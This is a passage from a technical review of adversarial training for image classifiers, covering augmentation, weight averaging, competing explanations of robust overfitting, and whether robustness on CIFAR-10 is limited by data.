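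Their learning rate also fell smoothly towards the end of training, which may have reduced the benefit of averaging, as in Addepalli and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. In any case, the ConvNeXt's gain from augmentation doesn't seem to have depended on averaging.

More recent work at this scale mostly varies other things:

- *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L (another transformer), all trained for 300 epochs with "stronger augmentation". Its ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser, so a comparison of the four networks can't isolate the effect of augmentation.
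- *Generalist++* (2025) trains a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet on ImageNet with a three-step attack, and compares training methods instead of augmentations.
- *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks pretrained networks after five epochs of adversarial fine-tuning. Medium-sized convolutional networks that had already had adversarial pretraining took the first four places. A larger ConvNeXt with the same kind of pretraining came 24th under plain adversarial training, so a bigger network is not always better when training is this short.

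The third of these supports the view that starting weights matter. The brief remark by Singh and colleagues is still the most direct evidence of the effect of averaging on ImageNet.

### Training sets with unequal classes

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have equal or nearly equal numbers of images per class, but many real collections have a few common classes and many rare ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest. This version usually keeps about 14,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

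They used plain adversarial training with a loss that corrects for class size:

L = −log( n_y · exp(z_y) / Σᵢ nᵢ · exp(zᵢ) )

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, nᵢ is the number of training images in that class, and y is the correct class. During training, the factor nᵢ raises the predicted probabilities of common classes, so the network must learn higher scores for rare ones. The factor is dropped at test time, which offsets the network's bias towards common classes.

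With a ResNet-18, RandAugment raised the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy from 31.78% to 34.24% and the final checkpoint's from 26.97% to 33.44%. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose by two points. The other six augmentations tested, including cutout, mixup and CutMix, also beat the baseline by 0.7 to 1.9 points. With a WRN-34-10, AutoAugment gained 4.35 points. The listed training settings don't include weight averaging.

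Yue and colleagues contrast this with balanced data, where they say augmentation alone does not improve robustness. That overstates the difference, because Li and Spratling had already found gains on ordinary CIFAR-10. AutoAugment's gains there were about half as large, so augmentation may well help more when classes are unequal. The evidence that gains grow with the imbalance is rough, however. RandAugment gained 1.44, 1.04, 2.46 and 1.99 points when the ratio between the largest and smallest class was 10, 20, 50 and 100. At a ratio of 50, halving the batch size reduced the gain from 2.46 points to 1.11.

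They also compared training lengths, which the ImageNet work did not do, though over a much smaller range. Only the network trained with RandAugment benefited from going from 80 to 100 epochs. Its robust accuracy rose from 32.92% to 34.24%, while accuracy without RandAugment went from 31.95% to 31.78%.

To find out why RandAugment helped, Yue and colleagues restricted it to one of its 14 operations at a time. Changing the contrast was the only operation that beat the baseline, and Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize did clearly worse. They then drew five random sets of operations at each of several sizes, and robust accuracy rose as the sets grew. Even the three harmful operations helped in a mixture. RandAugment scored 32.12% without them, 32.5% to 32.8% with one restored, 33.0% to 33.5% with two, and 34.24% with all three.

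Yue and colleagues conclude that the variety of operations is what improves robustness. Their single-operation tests may exaggerate the benefit of variety, because RandAugment normally applies two operations to each image. With only one to choose from, it would apply that one twice and distort the image more. Their result seems to conflict with the gain Rebuffi and colleagues got by removing Solarize, Posterize and Invert, but Yue and colleagues' list doesn't include Invert, the most harmful of the three. A varied mixture may therefore make up for moderately harmful operations but not for one as harmful as Invert.

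## What does the sequence reveal about the causes of robust overfitting?

The height of the peak in robust accuracy and the size of the fall after it seem to have partly different causes. Augmentation can nearly stop the fall without raising the peak, while weight averaging can lead to a higher peak even when accuracy still falls afterwards. Most explanations of robust overfitting deal only with the fall. The best-supported explanation is that, once the learning rate drops, the network starts to memorise hard training images from which it can't learn anything robust.

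### The peak and the fall

Robust accuracy at the end of training depends on two quantities:

final robust accuracy = peak − fall

Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy from its peak during training to its value at the end. But people often expect a fix for it to raise the peak too.

Earlier results show that the peak in robust accuracy and the fall after it can change separately. Early stopping avoids the fall without changing the peak. In Wu and colleagues' ℓ∞ runs, cutout prevented most of the fall and also left the peak unchanged. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, mixup without weight averaging had no fall, but its peak was clearly lower than that of pad and crop. The lower peak may depend on the set-up, since Rice and colleagues found mixup's peak slightly higher than the baseline's.

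Weight averaging had nearly the opposite effect in Li and Spratling's runs with pad and crop. It raised the peak by about a point, but the fall from that peak also grew by half a point.

Learning faster doesn't prevent robust overfitting either. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, reached about 40–44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, measured against several types of attack at once. With the usual optimiser, it had reached only 25–35% by then. Several Muon runs still overfitted later.

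### Is it only a shortage of images?

Perhaps CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few, so the network runs out of general patterns to learn and starts memorising. If that were the whole problem, any augmentation strong enough to stop the fall in robust test accuracy should also raise its peak, because the network could keep learning for longer. Adding real images from outside CIFAR-10 did both, but mixup without weight averaging only stopped the fall.

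The usual reply is that strong augmentation also causes underfitting (a poor fit even to the training images), as Rebuffi and colleagues argued for strong mixup. An augmentation could therefore relieve the shortage and still lower the peak. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that CutMix helps Wide ResNets more than small networks.

But the reply also makes the shortage explanation hard to test, because one could blame underfitting whenever an augmentation fails to raise the peak. The claim of underfitting needs independent evidence, such as low robust accuracy on the training images at the peak.

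Removing images is a cleaner test because it leaves the remaining images undistorted. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, removing the easiest 10,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10's training set, lowered robust accuracy from 51.80% to 49.71%. Removing the hardest 10,000 instead, meaning those that networks misclassified most often during training, raised it to 53.36%. If only the number of images mattered, both removals should have lowered accuracy.

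So a shortage of images can't be the only cause. The hard images were still useful, because removing them lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robust accuracy also started to decline when the researchers removed more than about 20% of the training set.

### Fitting images with a small loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause in the losses of individual training images. They trained PreAct ResNet-18s with attack limits from 0 to 10/255. Under small limits, most attacked training images had small losses, and robust accuracy didn't fall. Under large limits, many had small losses and many had large ones, and robust accuracy fell.

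To find out which group of images caused the fall in robust accuracy, Yu and colleagues removed each in turn, with perturbations limited to 8/255. When they removed large-loss images at epoch 100, before the fall began, robust accuracy still fell substantially. Removing small-loss images from the start of training eliminated the fall. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after epoch 100. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes too weak on these images as the network grows more robust, and that fitting them further is harmful.

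Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), is meant to keep each image's loss above a threshold, set at 1.5 for CIFAR-10. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct label a probability of 22%, so "small-loss" images can include some the network still misclassifies.

One version of MLCAT scales losses below 1.5 up to that value. The other perturbs the weights, as Wu and colleagues do, but in the direction that most raises the loss on the small-loss images. The table shows robust accuracy for the PreAct ResNet-18.

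| Method | 20-step PGD, best → final | AutoAttack, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29% → 44.43% | 47.99% → 42.08% |
| MLCAT with loss scaling | 56.90% → 56.87% | 28.12% → 26.93% |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | 58.48% → 57.65% | 50.70% → 50.32% |

Loss scaling almost eliminated the fall in robust accuracy, but its peak under AutoAttack was about 20 points below that of plain training. Yu and colleagues expected this weakness and used loss scaling only to test their explanation. Even so, a flat curve at 28% provides little evidence about how to stop a robust network from losing its robustness.

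Weight perturbation gives better evidence, because it raised the AutoAttack peak by 2.71 points and cut the fall to 0.38 points. But Wu and colleagues had already reduced the fall to 0.7 points under PGD by perturbing the weights against all images, so targeting the small-loss images may not be what reduces the fall.

MLCAT makes the network fit its training images less closely. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that more than 40% of training images had a loss below 0.5 late in plain adversarial training, compared with 20% under MLCAT with weight perturbation.

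On this account, augmentation should reduce the fall in robust accuracy, since images that keep changing are harder to fit. Mixup and CutMix also mix the labels, which sets a minimum loss. If the label is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat, cross-entropy can't go below 0.61, whereas with cutout it can approach zero. This difference fits the 2021 curves, in which robust accuracy fell with cutout but not with mixup or CutMix. The minimum can't be the full explanation, though, because a network can still memorise a mixed label exactly.

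The account doesn't explain why weight averaging adds a further gain. The averaged weights aren't used in training, so they can't stop the network from fitting small-loss images.

### Memorising hard images

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, attribute robust overfitting to hard images instead. An ordinary label is "one-hot", meaning that it gives one class a probability of 100%. Some images lie close to a decision boundary, and the network should be less sure of them after an attack. It has to memorise these images to match their one-hot labels. Dong and colleagues claim that full certainty is the wrong target for some attacked images, not that the labels in the dataset are wrong.

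Networks have the capacity to memorise. Dong and colleagues used TRADES to train a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, and it still reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images. Plain adversarial training failed to converge on the same labels, and the researchers attribute this to unstable gradients.

They also found that the same images tend to be hard for different networks. They trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85, which means they put a random pair of images in the same order about 92% of the time.

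To discourage memorisation, they used temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average p of the network's predictions for each training image:

p ← 0.9p + 0.1 f(x)

The training loss then includes a penalty for predictions on the attacked image that differ from p. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, a sudden jump to high confidence increases the penalty. The next table compares this method with others on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack.

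| Method | Peak | Final | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Label smoothing moves the same small share of every label to the other classes. It raised peak robust accuracy by 1.3 points but left most of the fall that follows the peak. Temporal ensembling softens the target mainly for images the network is unsure about, and it raised the peak and reduced the fall. In co-teaching, two networks choose training images for each other and leave out those whose labels look unreliable.

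The running average of predictions covers about the last ten epochs, much like the average of weights in the 2021 CutMix experiments. Unlike weight averaging, temporal ensembling feeds its average back into training, so it can change what the network memorises.

### Are the small-loss and hard images the same?

Yu and colleagues argue against the memorisation account because removing large-loss images didn't prevent the fall. But the images they found most harmful had larger losses before epoch 100 and small ones afterwards, as we would expect if the network had memorised hard images. The two research groups may well be describing the same images at different times. Removing only the images with the largest losses at epoch 100 could leave many moderately hard ones to memorise.

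The training curves in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* support this reading. After the learning rate dropped, accuracy on the 10,000 easiest training images stayed level while accuracy on the 10,000 hardest rose. Robust test accuracy started to fall at the same time.

The same paper also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or hardest images:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
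|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, so most of them can't be mislabelled or unrecognisable. But a network adversarially trained on them did worse under attack than the 10% expected from random guessing. The hard images seem to contain patterns that help a network classify clean images but not attacked ones.

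Wrong labels can do similar damage. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), error under attack rose sharply as the researchers added wrong labels, while clean error rose much more slowly. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) extends the idea to correctly labelled images, because an attack can change what an image shows without changing its label. According to that paper, robust overfitting is the early part of a longer pattern called double descent, in which test error drops, rises and eventually drops again.

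*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) identified hard images more strictly. For each of four architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks with six methods and listed the training images that every network misclassified at its peak. The list had 8,979 images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10. They call these images "robustly unlearnable" only for a given architecture, because larger networks can learn many of them.

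They then built training sets from CIFAR-10 in which up to 20% of the images were unlearnable for a ResNet-18. The fall was larger when more of the images were unlearnable. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, a few unlearnable images can be enough to make the network memorise noise, which an attacker can then exploit on new images.

The number of unlearnable images doesn't by itself predict how far robust accuracy falls. WRN-34-10 has less than a third as many as ResNet-18, but in Yu and colleagues' plain runs, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about six points on both networks. Perhaps a larger network memorises its remaining hard images more completely.

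Lee and Chung's distillation results show how much the targets for these images matter. They used two teachers and five distillation methods. The student's robust accuracy fell by 7.23 points on average with a teacher that was very confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.53 points with an uncertain one. The two teachers differed in other ways too, but across a larger collection of teachers, uncertainty on these images was also associated with more robust students.

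If memorisation causes the fall in robust accuracy, augmentation should help by changing each hard image every time the network sees it. The direct evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues found that augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units) had little effect on whether a network could memorise its training set. Augmentation might still slow memorisation enough to reduce the fall within a normal training run.

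Mixup and CutMix should have an extra advantage because they soften the labels, but softer labels aren't essential for reducing robust overfitting. In Li and Spratling's experiments, AutoAugment nearly eliminated the fall in robust accuracy while keeping the labels one-hot.

Weight averaging alone shouldn't fix memorisation, because successive snapshots will have memorised many of the same images. But it could add to the gains from an augmentation that reduces memorisation, provided the snapshots' remaining mistakes differ.

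### Losing features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that robust accuracy falls because the network stops using features that classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps to distinguish a car from a cat or a ship but also raises the score for "truck". With a one-hot label, any probability given to "truck" increases the loss on a car. In this account, the network learns shared features early, then drops them late in training because this reduces the loss further.

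To measure this, they recorded how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the correct class, averaged over attacked test images of that class:

contribution of feature j to class i = g(x)ⱼ · Wᵢⱼ

Here g(x)ⱼ is the strength of feature j in image x, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight that the last layer gives that feature for class i. Each class has a list of feature contributions, and the cosine similarity between two lists measures how much the classes rely on the same features. Wei and colleagues added up the positive similarities over all pairs of classes.

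| Attack limit in training | Similarity score, epoch 10 → best → final | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 → best → final |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 → 25.6 → 9.0 | 36.9% → 47.8% → 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 → 18.9 → 8.7 | 29.8% → 38.7% → 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 → 17.5 → 8.4 | 23.8% → 31.3% → 28.1% |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average similarity across CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10. At larger limits, the network had fewer features shared between classes to lose after its best checkpoint, and robust accuracy also fell less. At 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the similarity hardly changed. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, under an ℓ2 limit, and in a small vision transformer.

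They also analysed a linear classifier with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and shares one with each of the other two. Above a certain attack limit, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, even though a positive weight would make correct answers under attack more likely. With label smoothing, this happens only at a higher limit. This could explain why softer labels help, as with distillation, where the score changed little between the best and final checkpoints.

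Shared features decline along with robustness in these results, but this doesn't show that losing them causes the decline in robustness. Training towards one-hot labels might separate the classes' features as a side effect of memorisation. The score also isn't a reliable guide to robustness. At 8/255, it was much higher at epoch 10 than at the end of training, but the final network's robustness was more than five points higher.

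*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* reports a label-smoothing test that supports the memorisation explanation of robust overfitting. Smoothing only the hard images' labels raised robust accuracy, while smoothing only the easy images' labels lowered it. If soft labels helped mainly by preserving shared features, smoothing the easy images' labels should have helped too.

If the shared-feature account is right, mixup and CutMix should help because they train the network to give probability to two classes. The benefit may be small, since both methods pair images at random and seldom combine classes that share features, such as cars and trucks. Cutout could help by sometimes hiding the features unique to a class. Weight averaging should preserve shared features for a while because the average includes earlier weights, but it would eventually lose them too.

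### Other causes, and the role of averaging

All three accounts can explain why robust overfitting disappears under small attack limits, so that often-cited fact doesn't help to choose between them. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, based on the stability of training and on how complex a function the network needs in order to be robust.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack maximises the same loss that the network minimises, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The paper proposes that the attack instead maximise the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. Networks trained this way showed no robust overfitting. The objective is therefore a plausible contributor, but some augmentations also eliminate robust overfitting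 even when the attack and the network share one loss.

None of these explanations accounts for the higher peak that comes from weight averaging. Possible causes include disagreement between snapshots and the removal of training noise. Memorisation can explain why an averaged network still declines, since averaging leaves training unchanged. Preventing this decline doesn't guarantee a large gain from averaging, as Li and Spratling's AutoAugment runs showed.

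A useful experiment would track robust accuracy on the hard training images during a CutMix run, for both the latest weights and their average. If CutMix works by preventing memorisation, accuracy on those images should stay low after the learning rate drops. If their accuracy rises as much as with pad and crop while robust test accuracy stays level, memorising hard images can't be the cause of the fall in test accuracy.

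## Does it show that robustness is limited by data?

It shows this only in part. Adversarially trained networks become much more robust when they get more images. But CutMix with weight averaging closed about a third of the robustness gap between training on CIFAR-10 alone and training with 500,000 outside photographs, without adding any. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs have since closed the rest of the gap. CIFAR-10 therefore held much more information about robust classification than adversarial training was using.

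### What the claim says

"Robustness is limited by data" can mean at least three things:

1. In some mathematical models of data, every learning method needs more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy.
2. Present methods of adversarial training reach higher robust accuracy when they get more images.
3. The 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 contain too little information for a much more robust classifier, whatever the training method.

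A theorem supports the claim about mathematical models, and many experiments support the claim about present methods. Neither establishes the claim about the information in CIFAR-10, which is the one the augmentation results challenge.

### A lower bound in a simple model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved the theoretical result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, which Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) restate in *Robust Alignment*, each input is a list of d numbers:

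x = yθ* + noise

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and θ* is a fixed pattern that the learner doesn't know. Each number in the input has independent noise. If the noise isn't too large, a single labelled example is enough for high clean accuracy. For high robust accuracy, the number of examples needed grows about as fast as √d / log d.

A simple learner shows where the difference comes from. It multiplies each example by its label and averages the results, which gives a noisy estimate w of the pattern θ*. It then classifies a new input by the sign of w · x. Each number in the input provides a little evidence, and over thousands of numbers the evidence adds up, even if w is noisy. But under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker can shift every number against w at once:

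margin under attack = y(w · x) − ε Σ|wⱼ|

Noise in w tends to increase the sum on the right, which benefits the attacker. Averaging over n examples divides the noise by √n, which is why more examples help.

The lower bound applies to every learning method, but only for this kind of distribution, and it gives only the rate at which the required number of examples grows with d. ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 inputs, so √d / log d is about 4.7 times as large, but the bound can't be used to work out whether CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in this model, the extra examples can be unlabelled, and that a number proportional to √d is enough.

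### What outside photographs add

Carmon and colleagues tested this on real images in 2019. They took 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and labeled them with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. According to RobustBench, their WRN-28-10 scores 59.53% under AutoAttack. The original TRADES network, which is somewhat larger and was trained only on CIFAR-10, scores 53.08%.

Rice and colleagues also tried extra images. With a PreAct ResNet-18, the best robust error under PGD was 40.2%, compared with 46.7% for the early-stopped baseline. This 6.5-point improvement is far larger than any they got from cutout or mixup.

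The cleanest comparison comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, who trained the same networks with and without 500,000 outside photographs, using weight averaging and pad and crop in every case. The photographs raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 63.05% on the WRN-28-10 and from 57.17% to 65.88% on the WRN-70-16. Switching to the WRN-70-16, which is more than seven times larger, added less than three points with or without the photographs, about a third of what the photographs added.

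Besides using different images, the runs with outside photographs lasted the equivalent of 800 epochs instead of 400, used larger batches, and lowered the learning rate gradually. Longer training alone probably wouldn't have helped the pad-and-crop network, since it overfits, but the other changes may account for some of the gain.

### How much of the gap did better training close?

A shortage of photographs does not fully explain the gap between 54.44% and 63.05%, because changing the training procedure closed part of it. On the WRN-28-10, CutMix with weight averaging reached 57.50% with the original 50,000 photographs, closing 3.06 of the 8.61 points, or about 36%. On the WRN-70-16, it gained 2.93 points over the 57.14% network of Gowal and colleagues, or about 34% of the 8.74-point gap.

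So roughly a third of the apparent data shortage was due to the training procedure. But that fraction depends on the starting procedure, because pad and crop is itself an augmentation and the baseline already used averaging. The table shows the calculation for the WRN-28-10 from four starting points. In each row, the improved procedure is CutMix with averaging, at 57.50%, and the target is the 63.05% reached with outside photographs.

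| Starting procedure | Robust accuracy | Gain from better training (points) | Gap to outside photographs (points) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad and crop, averaging | 54.44% | 3.06 | 8.61 | 36% |
| Pad and crop, no averaging | 53.66% | 3.84 | 9.39 | 41% |
| No augmentation, averaging | 49.74% | 7.76 | 13.31 | 58% |
| No augmentation, no averaging | 42.27% | 15.23 | 20.78 | 73% |

Without augmentation or weight averaging, the measured data shortage would have been almost 21 points, and better training would have removed nearly three-quarters of it. The 36% figure is the fairest summary of what was new in 2021. A better training procedure would make it larger, so it isn't a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

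### Does augmentation count as data?

Someone who thinks robustness is limited by data could reasonably reply that augmentation adds knowledge that isn't in the photographs, namely which changes leave the label the same. Mirror flips, for example, teach the network that a mirrored cat is still a cat, which it would otherwise have to learn from more photographs. On this view, augmentation is an easy substitute for data, so its success confirms that data was scarce.

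The simple model above makes this exact in one case. Suppose we know that the pattern θ* is the same when mirrored. We can then average each example with its mirror image. This leaves the pattern unchanged but averages two independent noise values in each number, which halves the noise variance, just as a second independent example would. If θ* isn't symmetrical, the averaging distorts it, and flipping can do harm. Blanking out part of an example, as cutout does, only removes information in this model.

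An augmentation can therefore act like data if it expresses something true about the classes. Flips rely on the obvious fact that mirroring an image doesn't change its class. CutMix relies on a looser assumption, that a patch's share of the image should equal its share of the label. This is often wrong for a particular image, since the patch may show only sky.

The theorem about unlabelled examples doesn't show whether augmented copies can replace them, because it assumes independent examples and two versions of one photograph share most of their content. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers usually use augmented copies of the training images instead, because the convention in this field is to compare methods without additional data.

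The reply also doesn't explain the effect of weight averaging, which adds no knowledge about images. In the 2021 experiments, CutMix supplied the same knowledge with or without averaging, but it improved the best checkpoint only with averaging. If missing knowledge had been the whole problem, CutMix should have helped in both cases. At least some of the shortfall must have come from how training used the available images.

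### Images generated from the same photographs

Generated images are a harder test of the claim about CIFAR-10's information. In March 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues generated a million images with each of three models trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a code and rebuild them from it. DDPM is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. A classifier trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images then labelled the generated images.

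The next table shows where each image's closest match lies, using the LPIPS similarity measure described earlier. It also shows how much robust accuracy the WRN-28-10 gained with the best mix of original and added images.

| Added images | Closest match in training set | Closest match in test set | Closest match among themselves | Robust gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 6.71% | 5.76% | 87.53% | 1.07 |
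| BigGAN | 11.53% | 10.51% | 77.96% | 1.55 |
| DDPM | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% | 6.29 |
| Outside photographs | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% | 8.61 |

When generated images mostly match one another, the set is either repetitive or far from real photographs, and sets with fewer such matches gave larger gains. Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting, and training on a million of them alone beat training on the 50,000 originals alone.

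The DDPM was trained only on those 50,000 photographs, so its images can't contain information about cats or ships that wasn't in the training set or built into the model's design. Adding these images still closed 73% of the gap to training with outside photographs on the WRN-28-10, and combining them with CutMix closed 81% on the WRN-70-16.

Later work closed the gap completely. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used 100 million generated images, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model. The figures for both papers come from RobustBench.

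| Training images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pad and crop | 54.44% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10, CutMix | 57.50% | 60.07% |
| CIFAR-10 + 1 million generated, CutMix (March 2021) | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10 + 500,000 outside photographs, pad and crop | 63.05% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10 + 100 million generated (2021) | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| CIFAR-10 + 20 million or 50 million generated (2023) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

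In the bottom row, the smaller network, WRN-28-10, was trained with 20 million generated images and the larger one with 50 million. The WRN-28-10 scored four points higher than it had with half a million outside photographs.

This refutes the claim that CIFAR-10 contains too little information for robustness much above 57% or 60%. The networks needed more *examples*, and a diffusion model could produce them from the photographs already available. Adversarial training learns very inefficiently from a small set of images, and a diffusion model apparently learns from them much better.

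These results don't show that generated images are as good as photographs, because the later runs used 40 to 200 times as many generated images as outside photographs and trained for longer. The outside photographs also had labels from a classifier, some of them surely wrong, and came from a collection that differs somewhat from CIFAR-10. Fifty million new photographs of the ten classes would probably do better than 50 million generated images, but nobody has such a set.

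### CutMix on top of added images

If augmentation and extra images both make up for a shortage of examples, CutMix should help less once the extra images are added. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this in several settings, all with weight averaging.

| Setting | Network | Added images | CutMix gain without added images (points) | With added images, pad and crop → CutMix | CutMix gain with added images (points) |
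|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | Outside photographs | 3.06 | 63.05% → 62.06% | −0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | Outside photographs | 2.90 | 65.88% → 66.56% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | Generated | 3.06 | 60.73% → 60.73% | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | Generated | 2.90 | 63.58% → 64.20% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | Generated | 3.56 | 77.37% → 78.69% | 1.32 |
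| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | Generated | 2.16 | 78.31% → 80.38% | 2.07 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | Generated | 1.75 | 31.23% → 32.85% | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | Generated | 2.62 | 33.93% → 35.28% | 1.35 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | Generated | 0.49 | 60.90% → 61.09% | 0.19 |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, most or all of CutMix's benefit disappears when extra data is added, as we would expect if CutMix were compensating for a lack of examples. But with outside photographs, CutMix lowered the smaller network's robust accuracy by a point. If it only compensated for missing data, adding data would make it useless but not harmful, so the drop needs another explanation.

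Rebuffi and colleagues attribute it to the capacity of the WRN-28-10, which they consider too small to fit both half a million extra photographs and the CutMix versions. The larger network could still benefit from both, and in each CIFAR-10 setting it gained more from CutMix on top of added images than the smaller one did.

The CIFAR-100 rows fit this less well. There the smaller network gained about as much as the larger one, and almost as much as it had without generated images. Perhaps data was still scarcer on CIFAR-100 after the generated images were added, because it has far fewer photographs per class. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network's clean accuracy rose from 89.42% to 89.90% with CutMix while its robustness fell, which looks more like a shift from robustness towards clean accuracy than a general failure to fit. Differences of less than a percentage point are also uncertain.

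The 0.00 in the table is consistent with the weak CutMix result in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. CutMix helps most when images are scarce or the network is large.

### How far can more images go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the returns to more images directly. They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw almost every image only once, so memorising the training set could hardly have been the problem. They then fitted a formula to the test loss:

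L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Adding images shrinks only the middle term. B and E depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match exactly.

The phrase "limited by data" combines several limits that the formula separates. With good images, extra compute is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. For ten times the compute, the fitted exponents give about 3.0 times as many weights and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst generator (an FID of 35.54), they favour enlarging the network over adding images, because poor images help less.

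Image quality also limits how low the loss can go. With unlimited images and an unlimited network, the estimated loss is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. The difference of 0.08 is a rough estimate of how much the generator's imperfections add to the loss, and it is probably the best available measure of a true shortage of information in CIFAR-10. Its size is uncertain because it comes from extrapolating far beyond the experiments, and a second version of the formula gives losses of 0.55 and 0.52, a difference of 0.03.

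Most of the remaining loss has other causes. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect images, and estimate that reaching that level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many. Once accuracy levels off, even unlimited data would help little without better algorithms or networks.

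To find out why the prediction stops at 90%, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. If people would get all the other test images right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed them so much that they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Some looked like a different class. Without these 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

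The human study is small, and its participants also designed it. The attack targeted a network instead of the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. But if a change of 8 levels per pixel can stop people from recognising a horse in an image, no number of training images will make a classifier reliably answer "horse".

### The leading results in 2025 and 2026

The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, a WRN-94-16, reached 73.71% robust accuracy after training on 300 million distinct generated images, mixed with CIFAR-10 photographs at a ratio of seven to one. A second model trained only on generated images and reached 71.7%, above the previous record of 71.07%. At this scale, the classifier barely needs the original photographs, which matter because the generator learned from them.

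In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the WRN-94-16 first on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, a variant that adds a filtering step inside the same network, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. But an attack adapted to the added step reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. Bunzel (2026) uses the AutoAttack figure in *VanillaBench* and names MeanSparse the most robust model.

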